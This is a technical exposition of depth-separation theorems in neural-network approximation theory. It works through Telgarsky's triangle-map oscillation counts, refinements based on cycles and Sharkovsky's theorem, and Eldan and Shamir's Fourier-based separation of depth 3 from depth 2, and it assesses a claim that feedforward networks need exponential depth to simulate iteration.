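# Depth separation theorems for neural networks and the cost of simulating iteration

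## Networks, depth, width and the form of a depth-separation theorem

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The number of layers is the network's depth, and the number of units in a layer is its width. In approximation theory, the question is which functions a network of a given depth and width can approximate for some choice of weights, not whether a training algorithm would find those weights. A depth-separation theorem states that a small network of one depth can compute some function that networks of some smaller depth can approximate closely only if they are enormously wide.

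Theorems of this form were first proved in circuit complexity, the study of networks of and, or and not gates, where they are called depth hierarchy theorems. The classic one is Johan Håstad's 1986 proof that shallow circuits of such gates need exponential size to compute parity (whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd). The circuit results do not carry over directly to neural networks, because a network with one hidden layer and about d units can compute the parity of d bits, as Eldan and Shamir (2015) point out in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*. That paper and Telgarsky (2015), *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, started the modern line of work. Telgarsky's target is a rapidly oscillating function of one variable, while Eldan and Shamir's is a function of many variables that a network can approximate with far fewer units if it has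 one extra layer.

### A small network worked by hand

Most of the theorems concern the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, z): a positive z passes through unchanged and a negative z becomes 0. A feedforward ReLU network alternates two operations. An affine map A(z) = Wz + b multiplies the incoming list of numbers z by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants b. Then ReLU acts on each entry separately. With two hidden layers, the network is

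N(x) = A₃(ReLU(A₂(ReLU(A₁(x)))))

and each further hidden layer adds one more affine map and one more ReLU. Signals pass through once, in order and without loops, which is what "feedforward" means. The ReLU steps matter because without them the affine maps would collapse into a single affine map, and a network of a hundred layers could draw only a straight line.

A simple example is a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 1/2), and the output is 2a − 4b. At x = 1/4, a = 1/4 and b = 0, so the output is 1/2. At x = 1/2, the output is 1. At x = 3/4, a = 3/4 and b = 1/4, so the output is 3/2 − 1 = 1/2. At x = 1, it is 2 − 2 = 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, the network computes the triangle map, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls linearly back to 0.

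A second copy of the same network can take the first copy's output as its input. Starting from x = 0.3, the first copy gives 0.6. The second copy computes a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, and outputs 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The combined function has two peaks, at 1/4 and 3/4, because the first copy sends both of these inputs to 1/2. Every further copy doubles the number of peaks, so k copies give 2^(k−1) peaks. Telgarsky's theorem is based on this function.

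### Counting layers, units and weights

When one copy follows another, the last affine map of the first merges with the first affine map of the second, so the k-fold triangle map has k hidden layers of two units each. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) defines depth as the number of hidden layers plus one, width as the largest number of units in any hidden layer, and size as the total number of hidden units. This report uses the same definitions, so the k-fold triangle map has depth k + 1, width 2 and size 2k.

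The network for k = 10 has 61 weights and constants, but they take only five different values: 0, 1, −1/2, 2 and −4. The number of distinct weights can thus stay fixed while the depth grows. Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) counts distinct parameters separately from layers and units. Its hard function comes from a network with 2k³ + 8 layers, 3k³ + 12 units and 4 + d distinct parameters, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and d = 1, that is 2,008 layers, 3,012 units and five distinct parameters.

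Authors also count layers differently. Safran, Eldan and Shamir count the final affine map, as do Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021) in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only hidden layers and call the same network a 1-layer network. Their survey therefore describes Eldan and Shamir's separation of "3-layer" from "2-layer" networks as a separation of 2-layer from 1-layer networks. Telgarsky's 2015 paper also applies a ReLU to the output of each triangle map, which gives 2k layers for the k-fold map instead of k + 1. A difference of one layer is harmless when the depth runs into the thousands, but it matters a great deal when a theorem is about the step from depth 2 to depth 3.

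### One hidden layer is enough if width is free

The basic positive result about shallow networks is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko and others proved versions of it in 1989. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) showed that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired if and only if the units' nonlinear function is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding more units does not raise the degree of the sum. For example, if every unit computes a polynomial of degree 3, the network's output has degree at most 3, and such polynomials cannot approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely.

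In one dimension, a direct construction shows why the positive half is true. Suppose the target on the interval from 0 to 1 has Lipschitz constant L, meaning it never changes faster than L units of output per unit of input, and the permitted error is ε. We divide the interval into L/ε equal pieces and place a unit at each cut that switches from 0 to 1 there. Its output weight is the change in the target since the previous cut. The sum is a staircase that stays within ε of the target. With L = 5 and ε = 0.01, this takes 500 units. ReLUs do the same with sloping segments instead of steps.

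With d inputs, cutting each axis into ten pieces produces 10^d cells, which is 100 for d = 2 and 10^20 for d = 20. The universal approximation theorem does not limit this growth. As Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*, it gives neither a width that works for all targets nor a rate that is independent of the dimension. Some functions avoid the growth. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that for targets whose high-frequency components are small enough, one hidden layer of m units achieves an average squared error of order 1/m in any dimension. A function that is hard for shallow networks must therefore fall outside such classes, or at least have a Barron constant that grows very fast with d.

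*Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) proves that one hidden layer also suffices when error is averaged over any probability distribution on the inputs, even one that spreads over the whole space. The proof assumes units with bounded output, but it extends to any unit from which one can build a bounded, non-constant function. ReLU is such a unit because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there.

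A network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any target function whose average square is finite to within any positive error. So no theorem about approximation can force a network to be deep without also limiting its width. A depth-separation theorem about approximation can only show that shallower networks need more units.

Depth can be necessary at any width, but only when the theorem requires the network to agree with the target at every input. For example, no depth-2 ReLU network of any width computes the maximum of three numbers exactly. The graph of max(0, x, y) on the plane consists of three flat faces that meet along three creases, each a half-line that ends at the origin. Each unit in a depth-2 network creates a crease along an entire straight line, with the same change of slope all the way along, so a sum of such units cannot produce a crease that ends partway.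 A second hidden layer removes the obstacle, because the network can first take the maximum of two numbers and then compare the result with the third.

### The five parts of a depth-separation theorem

Reducing a network's depth can require more units, so a depth-separation theorem must specify five things: a target function, two depths, a bound on the width at each depth, a measure of error, and a distribution of inputs over which to average that error. Safran's 2026 theorem illustrates all five. Here d is the number of inputs, k is any whole number that is at least 2, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on d or k.

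| Part | Safran's theorem |
|---|---|
| Target function | A function of d real inputs with values between 0 and 1 |
| Two depths | k + 1 and k |
| Width bounds | Width C·d^4 is enough at depth k + 1; width 2^d / (2d(k − 1)) is too little at depth k |
| Measure of error | Average squared gap between network and target, at least 1/24 for every network that is too narrow |
| Input distribution | Uniform over 2^(d(k−1)) separate cubes, all very far from the origin |

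A network that ignores its input and always outputs 1/2 has an average squared error of 1/12 on this problem. The figure 1/24 is half of that, so a depth-k network below the stated width can at best halve this error.

Each part can change the strength of the result. Telgarsky's 2016 theorem averages the absolute gap over a cube, while the 2015 theorem counts misclassified points in a finite list. A network can have a small average error over a distribution and still be badly wrong in regions where inputs almost never fall. Theorems about exact computation replace the last two parts with the set of inputs on which the network and target must agree. Some theorems also cap the size of the shallow network's weights.

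The two halves of the theorem also differ in logical form. At the larger depth, the proof needs only one network that works, but at the smaller depth it has to rule out every network within the width bound, whatever its weights. The prover can choose the target and the distribution to be as awkward as possible. Telgarsky conceded in 2015 that his hard functions form a countable family, in no sense dense among all functions. A separation is evidence that depth can save units, but it gives little information about how often depth does so on the functions that people train networks to learn.

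"Polynomial in d" and "exponential in d" describe how the width bounds grow. Doubling d multiplies d^4 by 16, at any size. Adding one to d roughly doubles 2^d. With k = 2, and with C set to 1 for illustration, Safran's bounds come to this:

| Inputs d | Width that is enough at depth 3 | Width that is too little at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 51 |
| 20 | 160,000 | 26,214 |
| 30 | 810,000 | about 18 million |
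| 50 | 6.25 million | about 10^13 |
| 100 | 100 million | about 6 × 10^27 |

For 10 or 20 inputs, the theorem shows no advantage for depth because the exponential bound is still the smaller one. It becomes the larger bound at d = 24. If C were 1,000 instead of 1, the crossing would move only to d = 38. This is why constants get little attention in the subject, and why a theorem of this kind may be uninformative about a particular small network.

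"Exponential in k" has the same meaning, but with a different quantity in the exponent. In Telgarsky's 2015 theorem, the network always has one input, and k is the number of times the triangle map is applied. The deep network uses 4k units, while a network with two layers, in Telgarsky's count, needs at least 2^((k−3)/2 − 1) units to come near the same accuracy. At k = 23, the deep network uses 92 units and the two-layer network needs at least 512. At k = 63, the deep network uses 252 and the two-layer network needs over 500 million.

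### Recurrent networks and the claim about iteration

The k-fold triangle map is an example of an iterated computation, which applies a fixed rule to a starting value and then to each result in turn, for T steps. In a recurrent network, the rule is itself a network. The same layers, with the same weights, are applied repeatedly to the network's own output or to an internal state, so running it for longer adds steps but no weights. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) found that changing the number of iterations in recurrent networks and the number of layers in feedforward ones affected image classification accuracy in closely similar ways. One can also unroll a recurrent network by writing out its T steps as T consecutive blocks of a feedforward network. The unrolled network computes the same function, as *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual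 Perception?* (2023) notes, though it may be impractically deep.

*Iterate to Accelerate* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) claims that a feedforward network needs exponential depth to reproduce an iterated computation. It considers contracting rules, where each application brings any two states closer together and repeated application converges to a single fixed point. According to Theorem 7.1, an iterative network gets within ε of the fixed point in a number of steps of order 1/√ε, whereas any feedforward network that does as well must have a depth exponential in 1/√ε. For ε = 1/10,000, ignoring constants, the iterative network takes 100 steps and the feedforward network needs around 10^43 layers. The proof of the exponential bound relies on Telgarsky's 2016 theorem and on Eldan and Shamir's. The proof also includes the remark that unrolling t steps takes a network of depth t.

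Two statements about simulating T steps of iteration are easy to confuse. The width statement is that a feedforward network with far fewer than T layers may need a number of units exponential in T. The depth statement, which is Fein-Ashley's claim, is that a feedforward network needs a number of layers exponential in T. If the exponential is 2^T and T = 40, the width statement gives about a trillion units in a handful of layers, and the depth statement gives about a trillion layers. The width statement does not apply to networks with T layers. Proving the depth statement would require showing that every feedforward network with fewer than exponentially many layers fails, including every network with T layers.

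## Telgarsky's theorem: composition multiplies oscillations

Telgarsky published a short proof of the width statement for one iterated rule, the triangle map, in 2015 and strengthened it in 2016. The proof counts how often a network's output rises and falls as its input moves from 0 to 1. Widening the layers raises that count slowly, while adding a layer can double it or more.

### Folding the interval

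Telgarsky's version of the triangle map passes the output of the two-unit network through a third ReLU:

f(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2))

The outer ReLU changes the value only when x > 1. The expression inside it is negative there (at x = 1.5 it is 3 − 4 = −1), and the ReLU turns it into 0, so f is 0 everywhere outside the interval from 0 to 1.

Let f^k stand for k applications of f, so f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(f(x)). On the left half of the interval f(x) = 2x, so f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(2x), which is the whole graph of f^k squeezed into half the width. On the right half f(x) = 2 − 2x, and the result is the mirror image of that squeezed graph, so each application doubles the number of peaks. The 2^(k−1) peaks of f^k all have height 1 and sit at the odd multiples of 1/2^k, with zeros at the even multiples. For k = 3 the peaks are at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.

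Telgarsky's 2016 paper shows that any continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, whether its sides are straight or curved, has 2^(k−1) peaks after k applications. One example is 4x(1 − x), though its peaks are unevenly spaced.

The 2015 paper turns the peaks into a classification task on the n = 2^k points 0, 1/2^k, 2/2^k, ..., (2^k − 1)/2^k, whose labels alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. A network labels a point 1 if its output there is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Since f^k equals the label at every point, the deep network makes no mistakes.

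### Counting the pieces of a shallow network

The graph of a ReLU network with one input consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks. ReLU itself has two pieces. The proof depends on how the number of pieces grows when a network adds functions and when it composes them.

Suppose f and g are piecewise linear functions with p and q pieces. Their sum can only have a kink where f or g has one, so f + g has at most p + q pieces. In the composition f(g(x)), however, as x crosses a single piece of g, g(x) moves steadily in one direction and can pass through all p pieces of f. Each of the q pieces of g can therefore break into p, so f(g(x)) can have p × q pieces.

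In a network with at most m units per layer, a unit in the first layer applies ReLU to a straight line, which gives at most two pieces. A unit in any later layer sums at most m functions from the layer before, which multiplies the bound on the number of pieces by at most m, and then applies ReLU, which at most doubles it. So each later layer multiplies the bound by at most 2m, and a network with l layers has at most (2m)^l pieces.

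The number of layers is in the exponent of this bound and the width is in the base. Three layers of 100 units can produce at most 8 million pieces. Doubling the width of every layer raises the limit to 64 million, while adding a fourth layer of 100 units raises it to 1.6 billion.

### From few pieces to many mistakes

Let g be a function with t pieces. Its label can switch between 0 and 1 at most once inside each piece and at most once at each border between pieces. The count includes borders because Telgarsky's proof also covers discontinuous units, which can make g jump there. The label therefore switches at most 2t − 1 times, so the line splits into at most 2t intervals on which the label is constant.

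The true labels alternate from each point to the next, so g mislabels at least a third of the points in any interval that contains three or more. Intervals with one or two points contain at most 4t points altogether. At least n − 4t points therefore lie in the other intervals, and g mislabels at least (n − 4t)/3 of the n points. With 1,024 points and 50 pieces, for example, that is at least 275 points, or about 27%.

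For a network, t is at most (2m)^l. If (2m)^l is no more than an eighth of the number of points, the share of mistakes is at least (n − n/2)/(3n) = 1/6. Since n = 2^k, the condition is the same as m ≤ 2^((k−3)/l − 1). This gives the 2015 theorem. For any positive integers k, l and m that satisfy the condition, there are 2^k labelled points in the interval from 0 to 1 such that

- some ReLU network with 2k layers of 2 nodes labels all of them correctly, and
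- every ReLU network with l layers of at most m nodes mislabels at least 1/6 of them.

A recurrent network that applies the same two layers k times also labels every point correctly, because it computes the same function. Telgarsky counts the output unit as a layer, so l layers correspond to l − 1 hidden layers.

At k = 40, the deep network has 80 layers and 160 nodes. For l = 2 the condition is m ≤ 2^17.5, so a two-layer network needs a width of more than 185,000 to mislabel less than a sixth of the points. The second layer is the single output unit, so the hidden layer must have all of this width. For l = 10 the condition is m ≤ 2^2.7, so the theorem no longer covers a network of width 7. From 38 layers onwards the condition allows less than one node per layer, so the theorem rules out no networks. The exponential lower bound on width thus applies to networks with far fewer than k layers,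 and it falls quickly as layers are added.

### The 2016 theorem: average error and other units

A finite list of points is a weak test, since a network could be wrong at every one of them and right almost everywhere in between. The 2016 theorem therefore uses the average gap over the cube [0,1]^d. For every k and every number of inputs d, the theorem gives a function with two properties:

- a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 nodes computes it, and
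- every network with at most k layers and at most 2^k ReLU nodes has an average gap of at least 1/64.

The target function applies the triangle map k³ + 4 times to the first input and ignores the other inputs. Telgarsky fixes the other inputs, so that the shallow network becomes a function of one variable, and then counts the intervals on which each function stays on one side of 1/2. The target has 2^(k³+4) + 1 such intervals, and the shallow network has at most 2^(k³+2), about a quarter as many. So on at least a quarter of the target's intervals, the shallow network is on the opposite side of 1/2 from the target throughout.

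On those intervals the gap is at least the target's distance from 1/2, whose graph is a triangle of height 1/2. The peaks are equally tall and evenly spaced, so each such interval contributes at least 1/16 of an equal share of the total length. A quarter of 1/16 gives the theorem's bound of 1/64. A network that always outputs 1/2 has an average gap of 1/4, so the theorem rules out only fairly close approximation.

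The theorem shows a saving in nodes only for k ≥ 13, where the limit on the shallow network's nodes exceeds the number of nodes in the deep network. At k = 13, the deep network has 4,402 layers and the shallow one has 13.

The 2016 theorem covers what Telgarsky calls semi-algebraic units, whose output follows a polynomial formula within each of several regions defined by polynomial inequalities. These include ReLUs, step functions, and units that take the maximum or product of their inputs. The lower bound of 2^k nodes is smaller when the unit has more inequalities or polynomials of higher degree. The theorem also covers boosted decision trees, which are weighted sums of many small trees. They need more than 2^(k³) tree nodes in total, because a sum of trees adds pieces without composing them, so its number of oscillations grows in proportion to its size.

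The cube in 2k³ + 8 comes from these more general units, because polynomial units can raise the degree of the output at every layer and the bound on oscillations has to allow for that. With ReLU units alone, k layers and 2^k nodes produce on the order of 2^(k²) oscillations at most, so about k² applications of the triangle map are enough. Course slides from the University of Washington (2024) state this form of the theorem, with a deep network of depth and size proportional to L², a shallow network of depth L with at most 2^L nodes, and an average gap of at least 1/32.

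Telgarsky also proved a limit on what depth can do. The deep network fits about 2^(k³) points with alternating labels, but networks of that size cannot fit most other labellings. Given somewhat more than k^9 randomly labelled points, a network with a fixed layout of about k³ layers and k³ parameters will almost certainly misclassify at least a quarter of them, whatever its weights. The triangle map is hard for shallow networks and easy for deep ones because its oscillations follow a regular pattern that repeated folding can produce.

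### Merging steps into wider layers

The lower bound at ten layers is only 7 nodes per layer, so a natural question is how small a network of moderate depth can really be. An explicit construction answers it. After s applications, the triangle map is a zigzag with 2^s straight segments. One hidden layer can draw this zigzag with 2^s units, one for the start of each segment. For s = 2 the formula is

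f²(x) = 4 ReLU(x) − 8 ReLU(x − 1/4) + 8 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 ReLU(x − 3/4)

The slope starts at 4, and each later unit reverses it. The construction needs larger weights, up to 2^(s+1). The weighted sum can merge into the input of the next layer, as it did for the plain triangle map, so a network with k/s hidden layers of 2^s units computes f^k exactly. For k = 40 and s = 5, the network has 8 hidden layers of 32 units. The idea of folding a line into p equal segments with p units comes from *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014).

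Cutting the depth by a constant factor therefore increases the width by only a constant factor. Halving the number of hidden layers raises the width from 2 to 4, and dividing it by ten raises the width to 1,024, regardless of k. If s grows logarithmically with k, the width stays polynomial in k. With s = log₂ k, the network has width k and about k/log₂ k hidden layers.

Telgarsky's inequality shows that this is close to the best possible. Solved for depth, it implies that a network of width m needs more than (k − 3)/log₂(2m) layers. At k = 1,024 and width 1,024, the network needs at least 92 hidden layers, and the construction uses 103. So the required width exceeds every polynomial in k only when the depth is far below k/log k. The required depth never grows faster than k, because k hidden layers of two units are always enough. Fein-Ashley's proof of an exponential depth bound relies on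 the 2016 theorem, but the larger of the two depths in that theorem is only a cubic polynomial in the smaller one.

Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, sharpened the lower bound by counting each layer separately. A first hidden layer with w units produces at most w + 1 pieces, and every later hidden layer with w units multiplies the number by at most 2w. For a fixed total number of units, the product is largest when the layers have nearly equal widths. A network with h hidden layers that computes a function with p pieces must therefore have at least (h/2) × p^(1/h) − 1 units in total. For 40 applications of the triangle map, p is 2^40, and the bound can be set beside the construction:

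| Hidden layers | Units per layer in the construction | Total units in the construction | Fewest total units possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.1 trillion | about 550 billion |
| 2 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 | 1,048,575 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 2,047 |
| 8 | 32 | 256 | 127 |
| 10 | 16 | 160 | 79 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 39 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 39 |

The construction is within about a factor of two of the lower bound at every depth. Going from 40 hidden layers to 20 requires no extra units, and going to 8 roughly triples the total. The number of units becomes very large only for the shallowest networks, at the top of the table.

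The lower bounds in the table are for exact computation, but approximation needs nearly as many units. Arora and colleagues also proved that any network with 8 hidden layers and at most 107 units in total differs from the target by more than 1/8 on average. A network that always outputs 1/2 differs from it by 1/4 on average.

The sharper count also strengthens Telgarsky's 2016 comparison between about k³ layers and k layers. At k = 5, the 2016 theorem shows only that a five-layer network needs more than 32 nodes, whereas Arora and colleagues' bound shows that five hidden layers need about 84 million units to compute 125 applications of the triangle map exactly.

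Their paper also addresses Telgarsky's concession that the hard functions form a countable family. The kinks of the zigzag in each layer do not have to be evenly spaced. They can slide continuously without changing the number of pieces, as long as they stay in order and the zigzag still runs between its lowest and highest values. Each choice gives a different function with the same lower bound for exact computation. For example, there is a continuous family of functions that networks with k² hidden layers can compute with k³ units, while networks with k hidden layers need at least k^(k+1)/2 − 1 units. At k = 10, the deeper networks use 1,000 units and the shallower ones need about 50 billion.

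### Which other iterated maps are hard for shallow networks

Applying a map repeatedly does not by itself produce a hard function. If the output weights of the triangle map change from 2 and −4 to 1 and −2, the peak falls from 1 to 1/2. The new map sends x to x on the left half of the interval and to 1 − x on the right half. Its values all lie in the left half, where it changes nothing, so applying it repeatedly gives the same function as applying it once, and two units compute that function.

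Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem*, used this pair of maps to introduce a general criterion based on cycles. A cycle of length 3 is a set of three different numbers that the map sends round in a loop. The triangle map has one, since it sends 2/9 to 4/9, 4/9 to 8/9, and 8/9 back to 2/9. Sharkovsky's theorem, from the 1960s, specifies which cycle lengths force a continuous map on an interval to have cycles of other lengths. A cycle of length 3 forces cycles of every length, while a cycle whose length is a power of two forces only cycles whose lengths are smaller powers of two.

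A cycle of length 3 also forces a continuous map to oscillate, whatever its exact shape. In the example, let A be the interval from 2/9 to 4/9 and B the interval from 4/9 to 8/9. As x runs across A, f(x) must run across B, because f is continuous and sends the ends of A to the ends of B. In the same way, as x runs across B, f(x) runs across both A and B. So each time f^t crosses A, the next iterate crosses B, and each time f^t crosses B, the next iterate crosses both. Starting from one crossing of each interval, the number of crossings of B after each step is at least 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. These are the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 (the golden ratio) per step. After 40 steps there are more than 267 million crossings.

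The piece-counting argument then works as before. If a map has a cycle of length 3, its k-th iterate correctly labels a suitable list of alternating points, while a network with l layers of at most 1.618^(k/l)/8 nodes each mislabels at least a quarter of them. At k = 40 and l = 2, the bound is about 1,900 nodes per layer. This is far less than the 185,000 for the triangle map, because the argument uses only three values of the function. Chatziafratis and colleagues proved a similar exponential bound for any map with a cycle whose length is not a power of two.

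In a small experiment, the paper also trains networks with one to five hidden layers of six units on 8,000 points, arranged in eight blocks with alternating labels. Accuracy generally rose with depth and reached 99.04% with five hidden layers. This is weak evidence for the theorem because eight blocks correspond to k = 3, where the width bound is below one node. A single hidden layer of six units can produce the seven crossings that the labels require. The shallower networks did worse because training did not find such a solution.

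Many crossings guarantee a large average error only if the oscillations fill a fair share of the interval. *Better Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks through the lens of Dynamical Systems* (Chatziafratis, Nagarajan and Panageas, 2020) gives a condition for this. Let ρ be the factor by which the number of oscillations grows per step, and let L be the map's Lipschitz constant. After k steps the slope is at most L^k, so an oscillation of a given height must be at least a constant divided by L^k wide. There are about ρ^k oscillations, so together they fill at least about (ρ/L)^k of the interval. If L = ρ, as for the triangle map, where both are 2, this share stays constant as k grows, and shallow networks have an average error of at least some constant. If L > ρ, the guaranteed share shrinks towards zero.

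The 2020 paper also raised the guaranteed growth factors for odd cycles. In the 2019 paper, the factor fell towards 1 as the cycle got longer. In the 2020 paper, it stays above √2 for every odd length, and is 1.618 for length 3, 1.513 for length 5 and 1.466 for length 7. For each odd length, the map ρ|x| − 1 on [−1, 1], with ρ set to the matching factor, has a cycle of that length and a Lipschitz constant of exactly ρ, so the bound on the average error applies to it.

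*Expressivity of Neural Networks via Chaotic Itineraries beyond Sharkovsky's Theorem* (Sanford and Chatziafratis, 2021) shows that the growth of oscillations depends on the order of a cycle's points as well as its length. It compares two maps with a cycle on the points 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. If the map visits the points in increasing order before returning to 1/5, the number of oscillations grows by a factor of at least 1.839 per step. If the order is 1/5, 3/5, 2/5, 4/5, and the map has no cycle of length 8, the number grows only polynomially. For longer increasing cycles, the bound of 1.839 rises towards 2, reaching 1.999 at length 10. The factor cannot exceed 2 for any map with a single peak, and Telgarsky's triangle map attains this maximum.

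Sanford and Chatziafratis also constructed maps with a cycle of length 3 whose iterates have exponentially many oscillations, all of them tiny. A network with one hidden layer of constant width approximates these iterates closely, since missing the oscillations adds little error. To exclude such cases, Sanford and Chatziafratis assume that the map is symmetric about 1/2, has one peak and is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Under these assumptions, an increasing cycle guarantees exponentially many oscillations with a height of at least 1/18, and shallow networks below the width bound must have an error of constant size at some input.

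They also proved that some iterated maps do not need deep networks. Suppose a symmetric map with one peak has a cycle of length 2^q but none of length 2^(q+1). Its k-th iterate then has at most on the order of (4k)^(q+1) rising and falling stretches, and a network with one hidden layer of about (4k)^(q+1)/ε units matches it to within ε at every input. For the map with the order 1/5, 3/5, 2/5, 4/5, q is 2, and this width grows like k³.

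## Eldan and Shamir's theorem: one extra layer and the Fourier transform

Telgarsky's 2016 theorem compares networks with about k³ layers to networks with k, using a target function that varies with only one input. Eldan and Shamir separate depth 3 from depth 2, a difference of one hidden layer. Their bound is exponential in the number of inputs, d, and their proof works out which frequencies a network with one hidden layer can produce, rather than counting oscillations.

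### The statement

For ReLU units, the theorem provides two positive constants, c and C, that do not depend on d. For every d greater than C, there are a probability distribution over lists of d real numbers and a function g such that

- g takes values between −2 and 2, equals 0 at every point farther than C√d from the origin, and is the output of a depth-3 network of width at most C·d^(19/4), and
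- every depth-2 network of width at most c·e^(cd) has an average squared gap from g of at least c.

The weights of the depth-2 network can be any real numbers. The depth-3 network needs only weights that are polynomial in d, and the Lipschitz constant of g is also polynomial in d. Eldan and Shamir prove that c and C exist without calculating them, so the theorem does not show how large d must be before the exponential width exceeds the polynomial one. At d = 100, the polynomial factor d^(19/4) is already about 3 billion, before multiplying by C.

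The target g is close to a radial function, one that depends on the input x only through its distance |x| from the origin. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, explain why such functions look hard for depth 2. A hidden unit that computes ReLU(⟨w, x⟩ + b), where ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + ... + w_d x_d, changes only along the direction w. A depth-2 network is a sum of such one-directional functions, whereas a radial function changes in the same way in every direction. They compare the task to approximating a ball by a solid with flat faces, which generally takes a number of faces exponential in d.

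The comparison is not a proof, and radial symmetry alone does not make a function hard to approximate. For example, a small depth-2 network approximates the squared distance x₁² + ... + x_d² well, because this function is a sum of d functions of one input each. The hard target also has to oscillate as the distance grows.

### Two hidden layers compute a function of the distance

The depth-3 network approximates the squared distance |x|² and then applies a one-variable function to it. For each input xᵢ, a group of units in the first hidden layer approximates xᵢ² with a piecewise linear function. Each unit in the second hidden layer adds up the outputs of all the groups, so it receives approximately |x|². Together, the units in the second hidden layer approximate the required function of |x|², which is again done with a piecewise linear function. For the input (1, 2, 2), the sum is approximately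 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and the rest of the network approximates the target's value at distance 3.

The exponent 19/4 comes from the accuracy this requires. Matching a function of slope L on an interval of length R to within δ takes about RL/δ units. The target changes quickly with distance, and Eldan and Shamir bound its slope as a function of |x|² at order d^(7/4). To keep the final error below a small constant, the network must compute |x|² to within about d^(−7/4), so it must compute each of the d squares to within about d^(−11/4). Each input ranges over an interval of length about √d, where its square has a slope of about √d. The group of units that computes one square therefore needs about √d × √d × d^(11/4) = d^(15/4) units, and d groups need d^(19/4). The second hidden layer is much narrower, at about d^(11/4) units.

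The distribution covers the whole space, so the network also has to approximate the target far from the origin. Eldan and Shamir replace xᵢ² with min(xᵢ², R²), where R is the distance beyond which the target is 0. For any input farther than R from the origin, the capped squares still add up to at least R², and the second hidden layer maps every such sum to 0.

### Frequencies

The hard half of the theorem has to rule out every depth-2 network below the width bound. Its main tool is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. In one variable, the wave cos(2πwx) completes w cycles per unit of x. With d variables, a wave has a frequency vector w. It oscillates along the direction of w, completing |w| cycles per unit of length, and it is constant in every perpendicular direction. The Fourier transform of a function f gives the strength and phase of each wave:

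f̂(w) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πi⟨w, x⟩) dx

Smooth, slowly varying functions consist mainly of waves with w near 0, while sharp jumps and fast oscillations need waves with large w. Call the integral of a function's square its energy. The proof uses four standard properties of the transform:

- A function and its transform have the same energy.
- The transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms.
- Rotating a function rotates its transform in the same way, so a radial function has a radial transform.
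- Multiplying f by another function φ smears the transform of f, replacing each point of it with a copy of the transform of φ centred at that point.

Eldan and Shamir write the density of the input distribution as φ², the square of a function φ. The average squared gap between a network f and a target g is then

∫ (f − g)² φ² dx = ∫ (fφ − gφ)² dx = ∫ |F − G|² dw

where F is the transform of fφ and G is the transform of gφ. The last step holds because the transform preserves energy. The network approximates the target well exactly when F is close to G, and the number of hidden units severely restricts F.

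To see the restriction, take a single hidden unit whose weights point in the direction v. Its output is constant in every direction perpendicular to v, so it contains only waves that oscillate along v. Its transform is therefore 0 except on one line through the origin. The transform of a depth-2 network with k hidden units is 0 except on at most k such lines, whatever the sizes of the weights. (A ReLU grows without limit, so the integral that defines its transform does not converge. Eldan and Shamir use a generalised transform, which exists for any function that grows no faster than some power of its input.)

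### The distribution

Multiplying by φ spreads each line out by an amount that depends on the transform of φ. Eldan and Shamir choose φ so that its transform is 1 inside a ball around the origin and 0 outside it. Each line then becomes a tube with the same radius as the ball, so F is 0 outside k tubes through the origin.

The ball has volume 1, which makes φ² a probability density: the energy of φ equals the energy of its transform, which is the volume of the ball. In one dimension, the ball is the interval from −1/2 to 1/2, φ(x) is sin(πx)/(πx), and the density is the square of that. In d dimensions the ball has a radius R_d between √d/5 and √d/2, which is about 2.5 for d = 100. The function φ is again a wave that dies away with distance,

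φ(x) = (R_d/|x|)^(d/2) J(2πR_d|x|)

where J is the Bessel function of order d/2, a standard oscillating function.

This density has a heavy tail. The probability that an input lies farther than r from the origin falls only in proportion to 1/r, so the average distance is infinite. In 100 dimensions, about 2% of the probability lies beyond distance 100 and about 0.2% beyond distance 1,000. A ReLU network whose output keeps growing linearly, even if only in a narrow cone of directions, has an infinite average squared error under this distribution. The theorem holds trivially for such networks, so the proof only has to deal with the others.

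Safran points out that cutting off the distribution's tail at some large radius does not preserve the theorem, because an unrestricted ReLU network can have any slope and all of its error may lie in the tail.

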